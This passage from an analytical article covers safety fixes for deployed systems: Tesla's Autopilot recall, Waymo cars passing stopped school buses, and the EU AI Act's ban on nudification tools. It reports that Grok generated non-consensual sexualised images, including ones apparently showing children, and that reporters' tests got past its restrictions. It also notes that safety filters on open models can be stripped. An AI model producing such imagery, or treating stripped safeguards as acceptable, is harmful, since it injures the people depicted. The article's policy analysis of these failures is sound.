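| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions barely changed, so there is no sign that the update dealt with one type better than the others. But 20 crashes are too few to rule that out, and the proportions would also have stayed the same if the update had halved crashes of all three types. To find out whether crashes had become rarer, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Tesla held those records, so NHTSA couldn't calculate a crash rate without its help.

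NHTSA's test centre also tried the update with the cabin camera covered. Testers found no difference from the old software in how the sequence of warnings started. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that the improvement in warnings depended heavily on the camera. Some of the recalled cars don't have one, and drivers of the others can cover it with tape.

The optional setting was another weakness. In cars that received the update on the road, the setting was off until the owner found it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. If a share f of drivers turn a safety setting on, and it prevents a share e of the relevant crashes among them, the overall reduction is

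f × e.

If one driver in ten used a setting that fully protected them from accidental shut-off crashes, it would prevent only a tenth of those crashes, assuming those drivers had the same risk as everyone else. Cautious drivers are probably more likely to turn it on, so the benefit could be smaller. NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the setting on each week, and why it wasn't the default.

Tesla had also adjusted part of the fix after releasing it, changing the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the car samples the driver's attention. NHTSA didn't say whether this made the checks stricter or looser. A company that can update two million cars overnight could weaken a fix just as quickly, without changing the installation figures.

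Tesla had also released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of it. A manufacturer has to report how many cars have received a recall repair, but it can release an ordinary update without reporting this.

### Tesla's position and the present status

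Tesla calls the recall voluntary, and it did not accept NHTSA's analysis in its filing. In its notice to owners, the company says the affected cars are safe to drive. It attributes the added risk to drivers who misuse Autosteer by failing to supervise it, and it describes the update as further encouragement for them to supervise it as they already should.

NHTSA's complaint was about foreseeable misuse. Tesla is right that Autopilot is only an assistant, and an attentive driver could have avoided many of these crashes. But if a system works well enough for long enough that people predictably stop watching the road, reminding them that they are responsible may not change much. The update should be judged by how drivers behave with it rather than by how Tesla describes their duties.

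NHTSA still had the inquiry open in late 2025 and had not announced whether the update was adequate. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States. That limits how many cars have the old package, but owners of the recalled cars kept theirs. Nearly all of those cars therefore have the update, which NHTSA accepted as a recall remedy and then investigated for well over a year.

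### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's taxis have no driver to warn, so a safety fix has to change how the car drives. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, while the buses' red lights were flashing. State law requires traffic to stop because children may be crossing.

Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The school district recorded more violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but the company declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry. By then the district had counted more than 20 violations since the start of the school year.

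The district's proposal would have ended most of the violations immediately but interrupted service for a few hours on school days. Waymo's update kept the service running but didn't reliably fix the behaviour. A company confident in its repair could accept a temporary restriction and lift it once the repair had worked for a few weeks, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for AI models in general.

The failure was easier to detect than in Tesla's case. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could count violations without data from Waymo. It couldn't calculate a violation rate, because only Waymo knew how many stopped buses its cars had met. But the rule allows no violations, so a single recording after the update was enough to show the problem remained.

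### Grok's restrictions, one after another

In late December 2025, the social network X introduced picture editing with Grok, the AI system built into X and owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the "avalanche" of sexualised images of women and girls that followed, made without their consent and shared directly on the network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

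X's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to limit Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images and made the remaining users easier to identify, but it didn't prevent subscribers from making them. The separate Grok app and website also remained open to people who didn't pay.

Five days later X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where the images are illegal. That block depends on knowing a user's location, which people can often disguise.

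Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown did not consent. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them in private use. It did so in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) later in January, a drop small enough to be chance.

These tests show that X had mainly fixed the most visible route to the model, though the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Someone who couldn't get an image from the public account could still get it from the chatbot and post it. Competing chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, refused the same requests from Reuters, so preventing these images was well within the industry's abilities at the time.

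The problem lasted well beyond January. In June, Soares (2026) wrote in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that Grok still hosted and generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### The EU's test for image generators

European authorities already had some powers over Grok. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires a network as large as X to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. EU data protection law covers the use of people's photographs. Authorities opened investigations under both laws almost immediately. But Seck and Maier point out that the Digital Services Act may not cover a standalone "nudification" app, which exists to undress people in photographs and doesn't need a social network.

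The EU therefore added a ban to the AI Act. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Older products got no extra time. Companies had until that date to bring their systems into line, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release about the final vote. Euronews (2026) reports that the rules also apply to developers outside the EU who serve people living there.

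The law doesn't ban every system capable of making such material. For the company that provides the system, the test is

banned if intended for it, or if (foreseeable and not adequately safeguarded).

Material is "foreseeable" here if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A single freak output wouldn't count. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The table shows how the test would probably apply to some hypothetical products.

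| Product | Probable result for the provider |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing strangers in photographs | Banned because of its purpose, even if it has some filters |
| A general image generator with strong safeguards, whose provider fixes new bypasses | Allowed |
| A general image generator that users can easily trick, whose provider ignores reports | Banned |
| A landscape generator that would need extensive retraining to depict people | Allowed |

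Businesses and other organisations that use AI systems break the ban only if they use one in order to make the forbidden material. Generating such an image by accident doesn't break it, nor does lawfully using a generator that its provider should have protected better. The Act's definition of these users excludes purely personal activity, so private individuals mainly fall under criminal law. A separate EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making and publishing such images from 2027.

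### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 of the European Union's amending law lists measures that a provider could use. They include almost every kind of retrofit available to a developer, and a company could add some of them to a finished product much faster than others.

| Measure in the recital | What it means for an existing system |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Usually a new model, trained without the unwanted images |
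| Refusal training | Fine-tuning |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | New instructions and checks around the model |
| Runtime guardrails, content classification and filtering | Filters on requests and finished images |
| Usage restrictions | Limits on who can use a feature and for what |
| Abuse detection, and notice and action | Monitoring, plus a way for people to report misuse and get a response |

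Providers can choose among the measures on the list. They had about four months between the final text and the deadline, which was long enough to fine-tune a model or add a filter but probably too short to clean the data and train a large replacement. A provider with an existing generator would therefore rely mostly on measures around the model. The recital permits this, because it states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images. The rule applies to the product's output, so a product can comply even if its underlying model is still able to make them.

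An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, which makes filtering unusually difficult here. Recital 12 protects consensual uses, such as trying on clothes virtually, and some medical images. A cautious provider could block every realistic nude image of a real person, but that would also block those lawful uses. A provider that deliberately offers intimate images must collect consent and be able to demonstrate it. Seck and Maier warn that such checks could create privacy risks, especially for sex workers.

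The ban also may not cover some of the harm that prompted it. Seck and Maier point out that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, which wouldn't necessarily count as showing intimate parts. On paper, the restriction that X announced in January goes further than the EU law by covering revealing clothing. A company that did only what the law requires could leave many of those victims unprotected.

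Making child sexual abuse material is normally a crime, so a developer can't simply generate it to test its safeguards. Recital 13 allows legitimate red teaming and evaluation to check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. Developers in different countries may therefore have different ways to gather evidence that they comply with the same EU rule.

### Correcting reported misuse

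A provider has to respond if users find a way past its safeguards, so testing them once isn't enough to satisfy the ban. If the provider keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, recital 12 suggests tracking and reporting these workarounds, within the limits of privacy law.

If someone reports that a particular kind of edit gets past a generator's filter, the provider could disable that edit the same day, collect similar cases, retrain the filter and then restore the feature. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5 when it suspended access and later restored it with a new classifier. If the provider instead disabled the edit only in its most popular app, as X mostly did in January, the method would keep working elsewhere, and a regulator would have good reason to call the fix inadequate.

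### Open releases

The ban has no general exemption for open-weight models, but under Recital 12 the required corrections depend on what is reasonable for the system, including how the provider distributes it. The recital gives open-source releases as an example. After a reported bypass, the provider of an open model presumably wouldn't have to fix copies it can no longer reach.

This approach avoids demanding the impossible, but it leaves a gap in protection that grows with every download. It also makes the safeguards at release more important, and the law's wording on these is hard to apply. The provider has to allow for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". With an open image generator, a user may be able to delete a separate safety filter in minutes, which does not seem significant. Removing a safeguard from the weights takes some training, but a small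 adapter may be enough, and others can download it.

If "significant" refers to the effort required, a provider should expect such tampering and defend against it. If it means any change to the weights, the provider would be responsible for far less. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, since a safeguard that anyone can remove in an afternoon doesn't help victims. But open developers would struggle to comply, because current defences don't reliably survive fine-tuning. For a general image model, leaving sexual images out of the training data may be the most durable option.

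### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Seck and Maier objected to the drafts of the ban in March 2026 because they gave too little detail about which measures would be enough. Two providers could interpret "effective" differently and both believe they were complying. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no safeguard stops every forbidden image and an absolute standard would ban nearly every capable generator. Seck and Maier proposed that providers explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in a form that independent experts could test.

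Recital 12 of the final law offers a partial answer. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood in the specific case. Regulators can therefore compare a provider's safeguards with those of its rivals. In January 2026, a provider whose generator failed two-thirds of Reuters' tests would have struggled to defend its safeguards, because rivals refused the same requests.

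However, the recital doesn't specify how large a reduction is sufficient. If an image generator received as many forbidden requests as the hypothetical chatbot, a safeguard that stopped 99% of them would let through 100 images a day, and one that stopped 99.99% would let through one. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood, and a recital can't override the article.

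A fixed number would also have problems. Providers could tune their systems to an official test, and a limit that was demanding in 2026 might be far too lenient two years later. Under the EU's wording, the requirement tightens as the industry's safeguards improve, without any new legislation. That is good for potential victims, but it means a provider's unchanged product can fall out of compliance because competitors have found a better filter.

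The main weakness is that recital 12 doesn't require providers to publish test results, which Seck and Maier had wanted them to do. The word "demonstrably" implies that providers need to have such results, but outsiders will mostly have to try the product themselves, as the Reuters reporters did.

### Who enforces the ban?

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification app with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore risk at most €35,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business. Removal from the market is a much stronger threat to such an app than the fine.

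Many countries weren't ready to carry out that threat. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise AI products, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*, and the Commission can start legal proceedings against those that don't. In June 2026, the authorities were clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026).

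Once a country has named an authority, that authority also needs powers under national law. Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that her office had the skills to enforce the AI Act but no legal power to do so until the country passed its own legislation. It could act under data protection law in the meantime. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had already passed the necessary laws.

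When the ban took effect, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), which reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about the three countries. Belgium had chosen a telecoms regulator for the central role and set money aside, but its parliament hadn't approved the law or scheduled a vote.

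These delays should matter less for Grok than for smaller products. The amended AI Act makes the Commission and its AI Office responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to be both. If so, the Commission would start with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires from X, though it could also investigate directly under the AI Act.

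National authorities would usually handle a small app built on someone else's open model. Such an app is more likely to exist for the banned purpose, and its provider has less reputation to lose than a large AI company. In a country without a working authority, the ban still applies, but nobody can yet use the AI Act to fine the provider or take the app off the market.
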